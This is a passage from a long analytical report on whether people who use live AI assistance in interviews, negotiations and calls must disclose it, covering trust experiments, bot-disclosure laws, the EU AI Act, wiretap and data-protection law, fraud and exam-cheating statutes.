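The result for suspicion is only a correlation. Someone may have concluded that the replies were automatic because they found their partner cold. Later experiments such as Khadpe and colleagues' avoid this problem by assigning the AI label at random, and they confirm that knowing about AI can itself lower people's opinion of a sender. They also show that the loss of warmth depends on the message.

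Hohenstein and colleagues' second experiment, with 291 pairs, suggests that actual use helped because Google's suggestions tended to be cheerful. When the researchers supplied negative suggestions instead, the conversations became more negative. A sales tool that recommends pressing a hesitant customer could make a conversation worse in the same way.

In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues used AI to improve online chats about gun regulation. In October 2022, 1,574 people each chatted with someone who disagreed with them. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person more polite or understanding versions of their messages, and people accepted about two thirds of the suggestions. Their partners rated the conversation more highly, and both sides became more willing to respect their political opponents' right to be heard. Views on gun policy did not measurably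 change.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) extended this to group chats among 711 people, who could switch groups between rounds. When the AI's suggestions took other members' views into account, conversations were more positive and people with different opinions were more likely to stay together. Suggestions based only on the user's own view didn't have this effect.

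Everyone in those AI-assisted chats received suggestions, so they had good reason to assume the others did too, yet the benefits still appeared. This is weak evidence against the fear that the benefits of hidden help would disappear once people knew about it. Stronger evidence would require an experiment that gave two groups the same AI help and told only one group's partners.

### Admitting it or being found out

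Someone who hides AI use to avoid losing trust risks losing more if it is discovered. In Schilke and Reimann's 2025 experiments, trust fell most when a third party exposed the AI use, for example after running an AI detector. Schilke called this "the worst possible outcome" for trust. *How the Source of AI Disclosure Shapes Psychological Mechanisms and User Responses* (Choi and Zo, 2026), a preliminary experiment with 60 people, similarly found that "social-led" disclosure reduced trust more, and felt more like betrayal, than "system-led" disclosure.

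Being found out probably does more damage than disclosing, because the person has to answer for hiding the AI as well as for using it. *The Damaging Effect of Leaks* supports this with a Swiss survey experiment in which 2,208 people learned that outside groups had helped the government draft a bill. As with AI help, the sensitive fact was who had contributed to the words. People trusted the politicians less if the news came from a leak than from a press conference or a freedom of information request.

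The law forced the disclosure made in response to the freedom of information request, but it still did less damage than a leak. If AI works the same way, a candidate who has to disclose AI use on the employer's form would have a better reputation than one whose interviewer spots the overlay. But a user who is never caught avoids both kinds of damage, so some users would still do better by not disclosing.

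### How little of this comes from live speech

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text. Khadpe and colleagues asked people to judge written messages, as did Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins. The latter's experiment with 547 people found an "AI penalty" for messages written entirely by AI and for those it had only helped with. Participants in the experiments by Hohenstein, Argyle and Huq and their colleagues chatted in real time, but by typing. The players in Godazgar and colleagues' study couldn't talk at all.

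Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, did study live speech. They asked 17 people with experience of research interviews to conduct one with a co-interviewer, who was a member of the research team. The co-interviewer typed the interviewee's answers into GPT-4o and read out some of the follow-up questions it suggested. The interviewers judged these questions without knowing their source, then discussed them again after learning that an AI had written them.

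Participants thought interviewers had an ethical duty to disclose the AI but feared that disclosure would damage rapport. One wondered whether interviewees would trust the interviewer or the AI. Another worried that an interviewer who kept glancing at suggestions would seem to have lost interest, which could hurt rapport even if nobody mentioned AI.

These are fears about how interviewees would react, but the study had no real interviewees. A researcher played the role to keep the sessions similar. Ten of the 17 interviewers were novices, and Zhang and colleagues don't say how many interviewers held each view. The study shows that some interviewers feel torn about disclosure, but it can't show whether telling an interviewee damages rapport.

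The penalty could be smaller in speech than in writing, because listeners can also hear the speaker's tone and see their face, so they rely less on the words. An interviewer who learns about the software can also ask the candidate to close it and answer another question, which someone reading a cover letter can't do. But the penalty could also be larger, because people expect a spoken answer to come from the speaker. Someone who learns about the overlay halfway through a call may start to doubt everything the speaker has already said.

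### Prejudice or a good reason to know

Supporters and opponents of a disclosure duty can both cite the penalty. Supporters can argue that people change their judgments when they learn that AI was used because its use matters to them, so they have a claim to be told. Opponents can reply that people are prejudiced against AI, and that compulsory disclosure would expose honest users to that prejudice.

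Calling the loss of trust a "penalty" favours the second reading, because it treats the trust people had before the disclosure as the correct amount. In the example of the 100 job applicants, 63% of unassisted passes came from able people but only 30% of assisted passes did, so an employer who thinks less of a pass after learning about the software has corrected a mistake. The participants who thought a labelled apology revealed nothing about John's warmth may have reasoned similarly.

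People also seem to want information even when it lowers their trust. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no notice of AI use, a one-line notice or a detailed one. The one-line notice made little difference to trust and the detailed notices lowered it, but about two thirds of the participants preferred detailed disclosure. If they were just squeamish about AI, they might have preferred not to know the details. But the sample is small, and news readers have less at stake than someone choosing an employee.

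Godazgar and colleagues' game is better evidence of prejudice. The researchers assigned the labels by rotation, so the labels were unrelated to how well or fairly a player bargained. Players still offered less to opponents labeled as AI, even when they had read that the AI might represent a person. They may have done so because they expected an AI to accept less, not because they disliked it, but the person receiving the offer loses the same amount either way.

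The survey *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) found that some respondents expected to be misjudged in this way. One feared seeming "as if I don't think for myself." The survey also cites research by Kadoma and colleagues on how disclosure affects marginalized groups and hiring. If interviewers already doubt some candidates' ability, those candidates may confirm the doubt by admitting they used AI, while others escape that judgment. Schilke and Reimann add that a disclosure rule without adequate enforcement would put the people who obey it at a disadvantage.

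The other party's claim to know about AI assistance depends on whether the software supplied something they are relying on. The experiments can't settle this dispute by measuring how strongly people react. Many employers would react to learning that an applicant was pregnant, but that gives them no right to ask. An interviewer may overreact to AI and still need to know that the candidate read out its answers.

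By that test, a candidate who reads out scripted answers mostly deserves to lose credit for them. A van buyer can expect some distrust if their software estimates the seller's lowest price, but doesn't deserve it if the software only suggests handover dates. Marking a deaf candidate down in an interview for using captions is simply prejudice.

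## Why bot-disclosure laws mostly miss assisted humans

The European Union and a growing number of American states have bot-disclosure laws, which require companies or other users of AI to tell people when they are dealing with an automated system and not a human. Most of these laws apply only when software communicates with the person directly, so they don't cover a job candidate who reads AI-written answers to an interviewer.

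### California's SB 1001

SB 1001, the first American law of this kind, took effect in July 2019. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to use a bot without disclosing it if all of these conditions hold:

- The user communicates through a bot. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines this as an automated online account whose actions or posts come entirely, or "substantially all," from something other than a person.
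- The conversation takes place online with someone in California.
- The user intends to mislead that person about the bot's "artificial identity," in order to deceive them about the content of the communication.
- The user is trying to bring about a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

A candidate who reads from an overlay isn't a bot, because the candidate joins the call, speaks and decides what to say. The candidate also isn't hiding an artificial identity, since the interviewer correctly believes a human is there. An ordinary job interview probably isn't a commercial sale either, although a freelancer pitching for work might be selling a service. The van buyer is negotiating a sale but, like the candidate, isn't a bot. A deaf person who reads captions and answers in their own words isn't a bot either.

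A buyer who negotiates by text and pastes in every message from a chatbot is harder to classify, because the software writes the words but the buyer sends them. An ABTL (2019) article for business trial lawyers pointed out that nobody had determined what "substantially all" or "the result of a person" meant, and gave a semi-automated customer-service account as an example. Even if a court decided that the buyer's account was a bot, someone would still have to prove that the buyer meant to mislead the seller about it. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) notes that such intent may often be hard to prove.

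### The attempt to widen it

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have dropped both the intent requirement and the limit to sales and votes. It would have required a bot to identify itself when it first communicates with someone, answer truthfully if asked whether it is a bot, and not mislead anyone about being one. The person using the bot would have been responsible for meeting these requirements and could have had to pay $1,000 per violation.

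The bill would also redefine a bot as an automated account or application that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, and whose actions or posts are substantially all "outputs of generative artificial intelligence." This definition depends more on where the words came from, so the buyer who pastes in every message comes closer to meeting it. But the duty would apply only to people who use a bot "to autonomously communicate" with another person. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) explains that the bill's author agreed to this limit to exempt bots with some human oversight. A buyer who reads each message before sending it provides that oversight, as does a candidate who decides which suggestions to say aloud.

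The committee compared the exemption to a 2024 California law on AI-generated messages to medical patients, which requires no AI disclaimer if a licensed provider has read or reviewed the message. That makes sense in medicine, where the main worry is that nobody qualified has checked the advice. It makes much less sense in a job interview, where the answers are supposed to show the candidate's ability. A candidate who checks the AI's answer and corrects a mistake improves it and becomes responsible for it, but the interviewer still can't tell which parts the candidate knew.

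AB 410 never became law. CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) shows that the Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, but the Senate's appropriations committee held it on August 29. It had not advanced by November 2026, the last month of the two-year session, so California keeps its 2018 definition.

### Maine, Utah and the chatbot laws of 2026

Maine's law doesn't require any intent to mislead. The Maine Legislature's *Communications with Consumers via Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers chatbots and "any other computer technology" that someone uses in trade with a consumer. The business must give notice if a reasonable consumer might wrongly believe they are engaging with a human. That phrase about technology is broad enough to include an overlay that coaches a van dealer. But a seller who thinks the dealer is human is correct, so the dealer owes no notice. The prescribed notice would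 even be false, because it states that the seller is not engaging with a human.

The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a business that uses generative AI to interact with a consumer to say so if the consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. People in regulated occupations must disclose this at the start of a conversation, without being asked, if a client is interacting with generative AI in a "high-risk" way. These include interactions in which the AI collects health or financial data, or gives personal advice that someone could rely on for an important medical, legal or financial decision. The state can fine violators up to $2,500 per violation.

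The professional rule probably doesn't cover a licensed adviser whose software suggests how to overcome a client's doubts. The client is interacting with the adviser, and Utah's definition of generative AI covers only systems that simulate conversation with a consumer and produce their output "with limited or no human oversight." An adviser who reads out suggestions the moment they appear arguably provides very limited oversight, which gives the client some basis for a complaint. But the client would still have to persuade a court that hearing an adviser repeat the AI's words counts as interacting with the AI.

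Utah's law does stop businesses from defending a breach of the state's consumer protection laws by saying that generative AI made the offending statement. A dealer who repeats an AI's false claim about a gearbox therefore shouldn't expect to avoid liability by blaming the software.

The newer state laws focus on chatbots themselves. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted 11 states that had passed such laws by June 2026, with Hawaii likely to follow. All 12 combine disclosure and safety requirements with extra protections for minors. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest laws, which cover any publicly available AI service that mainly simulates human conversation.

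All of these states require the operator, the organization that makes the chatbot available, to disclose the AI to the chatbot's users. If such a law covered an interview assistant, the operator would have to tell the candidate that the assistant is an AI, which the candidate already knows. The interviewer isn't a user, so the operator wouldn't have to tell them anything. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) describes bills that would require a reminder every three hours, or even every thirty minutes, but in an interview only the candidate would see those reminders.

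### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies beyond trade but has much the same gap. Article 50(1), which has applied since August 2, 2026, covers AI systems intended to interact directly with people. Providers (companies that develop these systems or market them under their own name) must design them so that people know they are interacting with AI. The rule exempts cases where this is obvious and some law-enforcement systems.

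The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated July 20, explain how the Commission reads the article. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Paragraph 30 excludes "indirect or mediated human interaction," where AI output reaches someone through another person. The Commission's example, customer-service staff who use AI tools to help them communicate, matches the call-centre agent with suggested replies almost exactly. The same reasoning covers the candidate and the van buyer. The Commission also lists translation, transcription and text auto-completion tools as outside Article 50(1), so captions fall outside it too.

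The exclusion has a limit, because a company could otherwise avoid the law by paying someone to click "send." The Commission warns that the mere possibility of human intervention isn't enough for the exclusion to apply. If a service mixes AI replies with human ones, the AI replies need disclosure unless humans have "properly reviewed" them and sent them as the main participants in the conversation. For example, if an employee handles ten text chats at once and approves AI replies without reading them, the customers should be told that those replies come from an AI.

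Speech is harder to judge because someone who reads an answer aloud has to see every word, but may be seeing it for the first time while saying it. Paragraph 30 sets no minimum amount of review. A candidate who starts reading three seconds after the question has hardly reviewed the answer, but is still the person the interviewer is talking to, and the software never contacts the interviewer. So Article 50(1) probably doesn't apply, though a court could disagree.

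The result changes if the van buyer lets software bargain for them. According to the Commission, AI agents that negotiate or conclude contracts must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. The seller would therefore know if an AI agent offered $9,200, but not if the buyer read the same offer from the same model off a screen.

Because bot-disclosure laws mostly miss assisted humans, buyers have a reason to keep doing the talking themselves. In Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game, people offered less to players labelled "AI". A buyer who expects similar treatment can avoid it by reading out the software's offers. There is some reason to treat assisted buyers differently from bots, since a buyer who has to say each offer can refuse to make a foolish one and is clearly responsible for those they make. But the software can estimate the seller's lowest price just as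 well whether the buyer or the bot does the talking.

One duty in Article 50 can apply to an assisted human. Article 50(3) requires people and businesses that use an emotion recognition system to inform those exposed to it. If a dealer's software infers a seller's anxiety from their voice, the dealer has to tell the seller that the software is in use. This holds even though the dealer does all the talking, because the duty depends on what the software does to the other party. The Act bans such systems in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions.

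A private buyer using the same software to buy a family van would be exempt, because the Act's duties on users don't apply to individuals engaged in "purely personal, non-professional activity." The Commission's examples of such activity include students using AI to write their homework. An activity counts as professional if it brings someone regular income or is otherwise part of a trade, business or job, so buying vans for resale wouldn't be exempt. A job interview is harder to classify, because the candidate hopes to work for the employer but doesn't yet.

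The exemption removes only the user's duties under the Act, and other laws still apply. Article 50(1) applies to providers, so a company that sells a negotiating agent still has to build in disclosure even if all its customers are private individuals. But if the EU wanted to make assisted speakers disclose their help, it would have to narrow the exemption before the duty could apply to private buyers, and perhaps to most candidates.

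### Employers will have to tell candidates

Article 26(11) of the AI Act also applies when a human makes the final decision. It requires anyone who uses a high-risk AI system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, to inform those people. Some recruitment software is high-risk, so an employer whose program scores a candidate's answers will have to tell the candidate, even if a human conducts the interview and chooses whom to hire. A program that only suggests the interviewer's next question is less certain to qualify. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk.

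This duty, set out in Article 26(11), doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force a few days earlier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for this group of high-risk systems as December 2, 2027. From then on, an interviewer may have to disclose software that rates a candidate's answers, but the Act has no matching duty for a candidate who uses software to write them.

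There are good reasons to treat employers and candidates differently. The employer decides who gets the job, and a faulty scoring system could reject thousands of people who cannot find out why. A candidate's software affects one application at a time. Employers can also protect themselves by making disclosure a condition of the interview, whereas few candidates can impose conditions on an employer.

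Despite the difference in power, the employer needs the information just as much. That need is a good reason for employers to set a clear rule of their own, but a weaker reason for legislation, because employers, unlike candidates, can usually ask.

### Why legislators stopped at automation

California's legislators were thinking about fake accounts on social media. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) cites an estimate that up to 15% of Twitter accounts, about 48 million, were bots. It also describes Devumi, a company that used at least 3.5 million automated accounts to sell customers more than 200 million followers. Asking whether a human was behind an account made sense for that problem, at a time when no product could write interview answers in three seconds.

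One opponent of the bill, Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports, noticed this gap. It argued that most fraudulent accounts were partly automated but still "human-driven," such as 100 accounts run by one person as a full-time job. The bill's definition would miss these accounts. Consumers Union wanted the bill to target the harm, artificial amplification, rather than automation. But it admitted that it was unclear how to separate a fraudster's tools from ordinary ones, such as software for scheduling posts.

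The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, thought the original bill covered too much, because early versions would have applied to every kind of bot. In its letter of opposition, EFF (2018) relied on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as its power to silence them. EFF argued that bots often carry the words of real people, and that a compulsory label changes what those people are saying. For example, a label would ruin an artwork that depends on the audience wondering whether an account is human. A law like this would have to serve a significant public interest without restricting much harmless speech.

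EFF also feared that the bill would threaten anonymity. An early version gave large platforms 72 hours to investigate a reported bot and then label or remove it. A person wrongly labelled as a bot might have to prove their identity to get the label removed, which is dangerous for anyone who needs to stay anonymous. Platforms would also struggle to recognize what EFF called a "centaur," a human and a machine working as a team. Detection methods based on typing or mouse movements could flag people who use speech-to-text because of a disability. EFF welcomed the bill after the legislature dropped the 72-hour rule and narrowed the bill to sales and votes.

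The anonymity objection is weak when applied to live AI assistance in a job interview, because the interviewer already knows the candidate's name. Disclosure might reveal a disability or poor English, but a law could avoid that by exempting captions and translation. The compelled-speech objection is stronger for an assisted human than for a bot. In its analysis of AB 410, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied partly on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as technology loosens the connection between a machine's output and a human's choices. The committee also quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein, who thinks that restricting the speech of Frankenstein's monster probably wouldn't violate Dr. Frankenstein's rights. That argument supports a law about autonomous bots but not one about candidates,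 who are people speaking for themselves.

Such a law could still survive a First Amendment challenge. The committee notes that courts review disclosure requirements less strictly than many other limits on speech, and quotes a federal appeals court's remark that they are "routinely upheld." A duty confined to hiring or commercial sales would be much easier to defend than one covering every conversation, which would also apply to a nervous resident who uses AI prompts to question a mayor at a public meeting. EFF's objection is strong in that case. Since the First Amendment restricts only the government, a private employer can require disclosure without raising the issue.

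Limiting these laws to automation is also practical, because whether a human is in the conversation usually has a yes-or-no answer, while assistance comes in degrees. The committee quotes Eugene Volokh and other scholars, who warn that basing legal protection on the amount of human involvement leads to "murky line-drawing."

### Drafting a law for assisted humans

A law that covered assisted humans would have to draw a line like this. California's method of counting how much of an account's activity comes from a person won't work, because a single AI-supplied keyword can be the whole answer to a technical question. Defining the technology by its resemblance to humans doesn't work either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* criticizes a 2019 federal bill that covered software intended to "replicate human activity online,"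 arguing that this wording, on its face, would include voice-to-text programs for people with disabilities.

The following three drafts show how much depends on the wording.

- Draft A: anyone who uses AI during a live conversation must tell the other party.
- Draft B: anyone who uses software that suggests words for them to say or write during a live conversation must tell the other party.
- Draft C: anyone who uses software that responds to a live conversation by supplying an answer, fact, argument or offer for them to use must tell the other party.

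The table applies them to common tools, assuming that each tool uses AI.

| Tool | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions of the other party's speech | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Translation of the user's own words | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Spell-checker in a typed chat | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Keyword prompts | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |
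| Full scripted answers | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Estimate of the seller's lowest price | Covered | Not covered | Unclear |

Draft A is too broad. It would make a deaf candidate disclose their captions, and it would cover so many ordinary programs, including noise reduction in video calls, that people would stop paying attention to the disclosures. Draft B exempts captions but not translation or spell-checkers. It also doesn't cover an estimate of the seller's lowest price. Sellers have the most reason to know about this kind of help, because the buyer uses the number without ever saying it.

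Draft C comes closest, because it depends on whether the software supplies substance and not on whether it touches the user's words. But it needs an addition to cover software that analyses the other party. Article 50(3) of the AI Act provides a model, since it already makes a user disclose one kind of analysis. The law would also have to limit who owes the duty and in which conversations. A fuller version might read like this:

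> A candidate in a job interview, or a person negotiating for a business, must tell the other party before using software that supplies an answer, fact, argument or offer in response to the conversation, or that analyses the other party to estimate what they feel or would accept. Nobody has to disclose software that only transcribes or translates what people say, or corrects their spelling and grammar.

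Under this version, the candidate with scripted answers must disclose the assistance, and so must a van dealer whose software estimates the seller's minimum price. A private van buyer doesn't have to, which is consistent with the case for disclosure being weaker between two private individuals. The deaf candidate doesn't have to disclose their captions unless the same program also suggests answers, though other laws might still require them to mention that the software records the call. The draft leaves out exams because disclosure can't make an assisted pass valid.

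The exemption would have to exclude any grammar correction that changes the meaning, because a tool that changes "this takes linear time" to "this takes logarithmic time" has corrected a candidate's computer science. A person who can't speak may use a device that predicts whole sentences from the conversation and might supply substance as well as words. The draft would need to let that person disclose the device to the human resources department only.

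Call centres present the opposite problem. Software that reminds an agent when a customer's contract ends is supplying a fact, so the draft would require a notice on nearly every call. The easiest way to comply would be a recorded message saying that staff may use AI, which customers would soon learn to ignore. The European Commission warns of this "banner blindness" in its guidelines and rejects general notices such as "Services on this website use AI" as insufficient. A better rule might exempt routine facts from the company's own records but still require a specific notice when software coaches the agent to overcome a customer's objections. Each such exemption makes the law fairer but harder to follow, because the agent has to know what the software is doing with each suggestion.

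## Other legal duties that can force disclosure

Almost no bot-disclosure law covers a van buyer who reads out an AI's offers. But if the buyer is in California and the software transcribes what the seller says, a 1967 wiretapping law may require the seller's consent. Laws on data protection, fraud, exams and testimony can also apply to live AI assistance, even though they don't mention it.

### Whose consent a recording needs

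US federal law generally lets people record their own conversations without telling anyone. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Introduction to the Reporter's Recording Guide* calls this one-party consent, because only one participant has to agree, and that can be the person recording. According to the US Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, the main limit is that consent is no defence for someone who records in order to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as fraud).

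About 11 states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, generally require everyone's consent to record a conversation. Consent can be implied, so someone who hears a warning about recording and keeps talking has usually agreed. Calls between states are harder because the states' laws may conflict. For example, a candidate in Virginia, where one party's consent is enough, might secretly record a phone interview with a manager in Maryland, where everyone must consent. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, some courts apply the law where the recording device is, and others apply the law where the recorded person is.

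California's Invasion of Privacy Act is the law that plaintiffs use most against AI products. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 632* gives its main rule on recording, which makes it a crime to record a "confidential communication" with an electronic device unless all parties consent. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500 and imprisonment. A conversation is confidential if the circumstances reasonably suggest that someone wants to keep it among the participants, but not if they should expect others to overhear or record it. A private video interview would probably qualify.

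Section 632.7 covers calls on mobile and cordless phones, confidential or not. In *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021), the California Supreme Court held that this section binds people who record their own calls as well as outsiders. Victims can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving actual damages, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026).

Asking for consent to record doesn't reveal that the program is also giving advice. A candidate could say, "I have a note-taker running, is that all right?" and then read out the answers the same program writes. A candidate who types each question into a chatbot by hand records no speech, so these rules wouldn't require asking for consent at all.

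Section 632 exempts hearing aids and similar devices that let people with impaired hearing hear ordinary sounds. Captions turn sounds into text instead, so it's unclear whether the exemption covers a deaf candidate who uses them.

### The friend on the earpiece in California

Another part of the Act, section 631, prohibits outsiders from learning the contents of a call in transit without everyone's consent. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained the rule through two older cases. In *Rogers v. Ulrich*, a man who taped his own phone call hadn't violated section 631, because the other person knew he was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark*, a woman asked someone to listen secretly to her call with her ex-husband. The California Supreme Court let the ex-husband's claim proceed, distinguishing retelling a call later from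 its "simultaneous dissemination to an unannounced second auditor," whether a person or a machine.

If a van buyer in California has a friend listen silently to a phone call with the seller and whisper advice, the friend needs the seller's consent. A mechanic the buyer calls afterwards doesn't need consent, because the mechanic didn't listen to the call with the seller. The law treats human and AI advisers alike here.

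Courts disagree about whether to treat an AI company as a recording tool used by its customer or as a third party secretly listening in. Some ask whether the company merely acts as an extension of its customer, while others ask whether it is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes, such as improving its models. In *Taylor*, a woman ordered from Domino's by phone and gave her card details to ConverseNow's voice assistant, believing that only Domino's was on the line. The judge applied the capability test and refused to dismiss the case, partly because ConverseNow wrote on its website about learning from millions of calls.

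A federal appeals court was more demanding in a 2025 case about the shoe company Converse's website chat. Fisher Phillips reports that the claim failed partly because nobody had shown that the chat vendor read the messages or tried to. That defence is weaker for live AI assistance, because the software has to process what the other party said to suggest a reply.

Section 631 probably doesn't apply if the whole program runs on the buyer's laptop and its maker receives nothing, because the program then closely resembles the tape recorder in *Rogers*. Section 632 still might, because participants can violate it by recording. A buyer whose program immediately deletes everything could argue that it never recorded the call, but Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) warns that privacy statutes may cover tools that transcribe speech without storing the audio.

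Many "local" products also do only part of the work locally. Hedy, a meeting-assistant company, admits that its software transcribes audio on the user's device but by default sends the full transcript to a remote language model, so the seller's words leave the laptop even though the audio does not.

### Lawsuits over note-takers and call software

*Ambriz v. Google* is the case closest to live AI assistance. According to Goodwin (2025), the plaintiffs had called companies whose human agents used Google software that transcribed the call and suggested replies. The table shows the status of this and similar cases as of their latest reported ruling or filing.

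| Case | What the software does | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google* | Transcribes customer calls and suggests replies to agents | Judge let the case proceed in February 2025; the parties were disputing amended claims in August 2026 |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Takes restaurant orders by phone | Judge let the case proceed in August 2025 |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | Records and analyses customer calls | Judge let the case proceed in November 2025 |
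| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | Transcribes and analyses calls to dental clinics | Judge dismissed the federal claim in January 2026 |
| *In re Otter.AI* | Transcribes online meetings | Judge let the main claims proceed in August 2026 |
| *Chamberlain v. Granola* | Transcribes meetings without joining them | Plaintiff sued in July 2026 |

These rulings mostly decide whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true, so they don't establish that any company broke the law. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the company in the Otter case argued that it only provided a service to the meeting's host. The judge thought the plaintiffs could plausibly call the company an eavesdropper, because they alleged that it used conversations to develop its own models.

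In *Lisota*, the phone company RingCentral won under an exception in federal law because transcribing and analysing calls was essential to the communication service it sold, according to *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026). An interview assistant that runs on top of another company's video call service would have more trouble using this exception, since it doesn't provide the call.

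Granola's product most resembles a hidden overlay because it takes sound directly from the user's computer. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) quotes its advertising: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." The plaintiff never used Granola but says it captured her in someone else's meeting. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains that the customer's own consent would normally satisfy federal law. The plaintiff argues that an exception applies because Granola intercepted the conversation in order to violate California's law and others. That argument is debatable because the exception requires an independent crime or tort, and here the recording itself is much of the alleged wrong.

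A vague notice may not be enough either. In a separate suit against the voice-AI company SoundHound, a woman who had called a Chipotle restaurant heard that the call "will be recorded." She argues that this didn't tell her an AI company would receive her words and use them for its own purposes. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) similarly says of California's law on companion chatbots that telling people they are talking to an AI isn't the same as getting their consent to be recorded.

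An early version of California's SB 690 would have lifted the Act's main prohibitions for any "commercial business purpose." Supporters complained of abusive suits over ordinary website tracking, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the exemption could shield genuine violations of privacy. The bill was then narrowed, and the version the governor signed in 2026 covers only suits over tools that collect addressing data but not the content of conversations (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2026). The rules on recording conversations therefore still apply to businesses.

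### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring disclosure of the assistance itself. Under Article 13, anyone who collects personal data from a person, and decides why and how to use it, must tell that person at the time who is collecting it, why, and who will receive it. A van dealer whose software analyses a private seller's answers to estimate the lowest price they would accept would have to disclose that purpose. Telling the seller only that calls are transcribed would not be enough.

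This duty requires the dealer to inform the seller, but not always to ask for consent. The dealer might instead rely on its "legitimate interests," if the seller's interests don't outweigh them. The seller would then have a right to object.

The GDPR usually wouldn't require a private buyer to tell the seller anything, because it doesn't apply to individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity." The EU's Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that a man's home security camera fell outside the exemption because it also filmed the public street. Buying a family van by video is still probably a household activity, but a job interview is as hard to classify under the GDPR as under the AI Act.

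The exemption doesn't cover a software company that keeps the seller's words to train its own models. Under Article 14, a company that gets a person's data from someone else generally has up to a month to inform that person, and doesn't have to if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The company may not know how to contact the seller, and a notice that arrives a month after the sale wouldn't help the seller bargain.

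### Fraud in a job interview

A candidate who reads out a correct explanation of a sorting algorithm has said something true. An employer suing for fraud in the United States generally has to show that the candidate knowingly misrepresented a material fact to influence the hiring decision, and that the employer justifiably relied on the misrepresentation and lost money as a result.

A false statement is easiest to identify when the software makes up experience. "I led the database migration at my last company" is a lie if the candidate didn't, no matter who wrote the sentence. If the software supplies a correct technical answer, the employer has to argue that the candidate misrepresented their ability by not disclosing the help. That argument is stronger here than in the van sale because the candidate's ability is much of what the employer is paying for.

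A signed "no AI" statement makes the falsehood easier to prove. If the candidate signs it before the interview, though, it is a promise ("I will not use AI") rather than a statement of fact ("I did not use AI"), and breaking a promise isn't fraud unless the candidate never intended to keep it. An overlay already running when the candidate signed would be good evidence that they never intended to.

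The employer must also show that it relied on the statement, which is hard if the interviewer noticed the candidate's eyes moving along lines of text and hired them anyway. Loss may be even harder to show. The employer has lost little if the employee does good work. If the employee fails, the employer might claim wages and training costs, but would have to show that the deception, rather than an ordinary hiring mistake, caused the loss. Few cases would be worth the expense, particularly since most American employers can dismiss someone without proving fraud.

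Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person in England commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or cause a loss, even if nobody believes it or loses money. Jon Andrewes became a hospice's chief executive by lying about his degrees and experience, and went to prison for two years although his appraisals had been good. In *R v Andrewes* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that the state could confiscate the difference between his pay and what he would have earned without the lies. A job candidate who signs a false statement that they did not use AI could commit the same offence, though prosecutors would have to prove dishonesty and might decide that one interview doesn't justify a trial.

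### Exam-cheating laws

China punishes people who organize exam cheating or sell tools for it much more severely than most examinees who cheat. Article 284-1 of its Criminal Law, in force since 2015, covers national exams prescribed by law. People who organize cheating, or supply equipment for it, face up to three years in prison, or three to seven years in serious cases. A 2019 interpretation by China's highest court and its chief prosecutors' office counts programs designed for cheating as equipment, so someone who sells a program that shows answers in a hidden window during such an exam could go to prison. An examinee who uses one typically faces administrative penalties, such as losing their result or, in serious cases, a ban of one to three years from the exams concerned. Article 284-1 doesn't cover a private company's job interviews, so a candidate who used the same program there could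 still be liable for dishonesty, but not for exam cheating.

India's Public Examinations (Prevention of Unfair Means) Act 2024 separates helpers from candidates more sharply. Anyone who helps a candidate without authorization in a covered exam faces three to five years in prison, and organized cheating carries five to ten. The Act leaves candidates to the exam authorities' own rules. Some Indian states are harsher on candidates. Under Rajasthan's 2022 law on recruitment exams, they face up to three years in prison.

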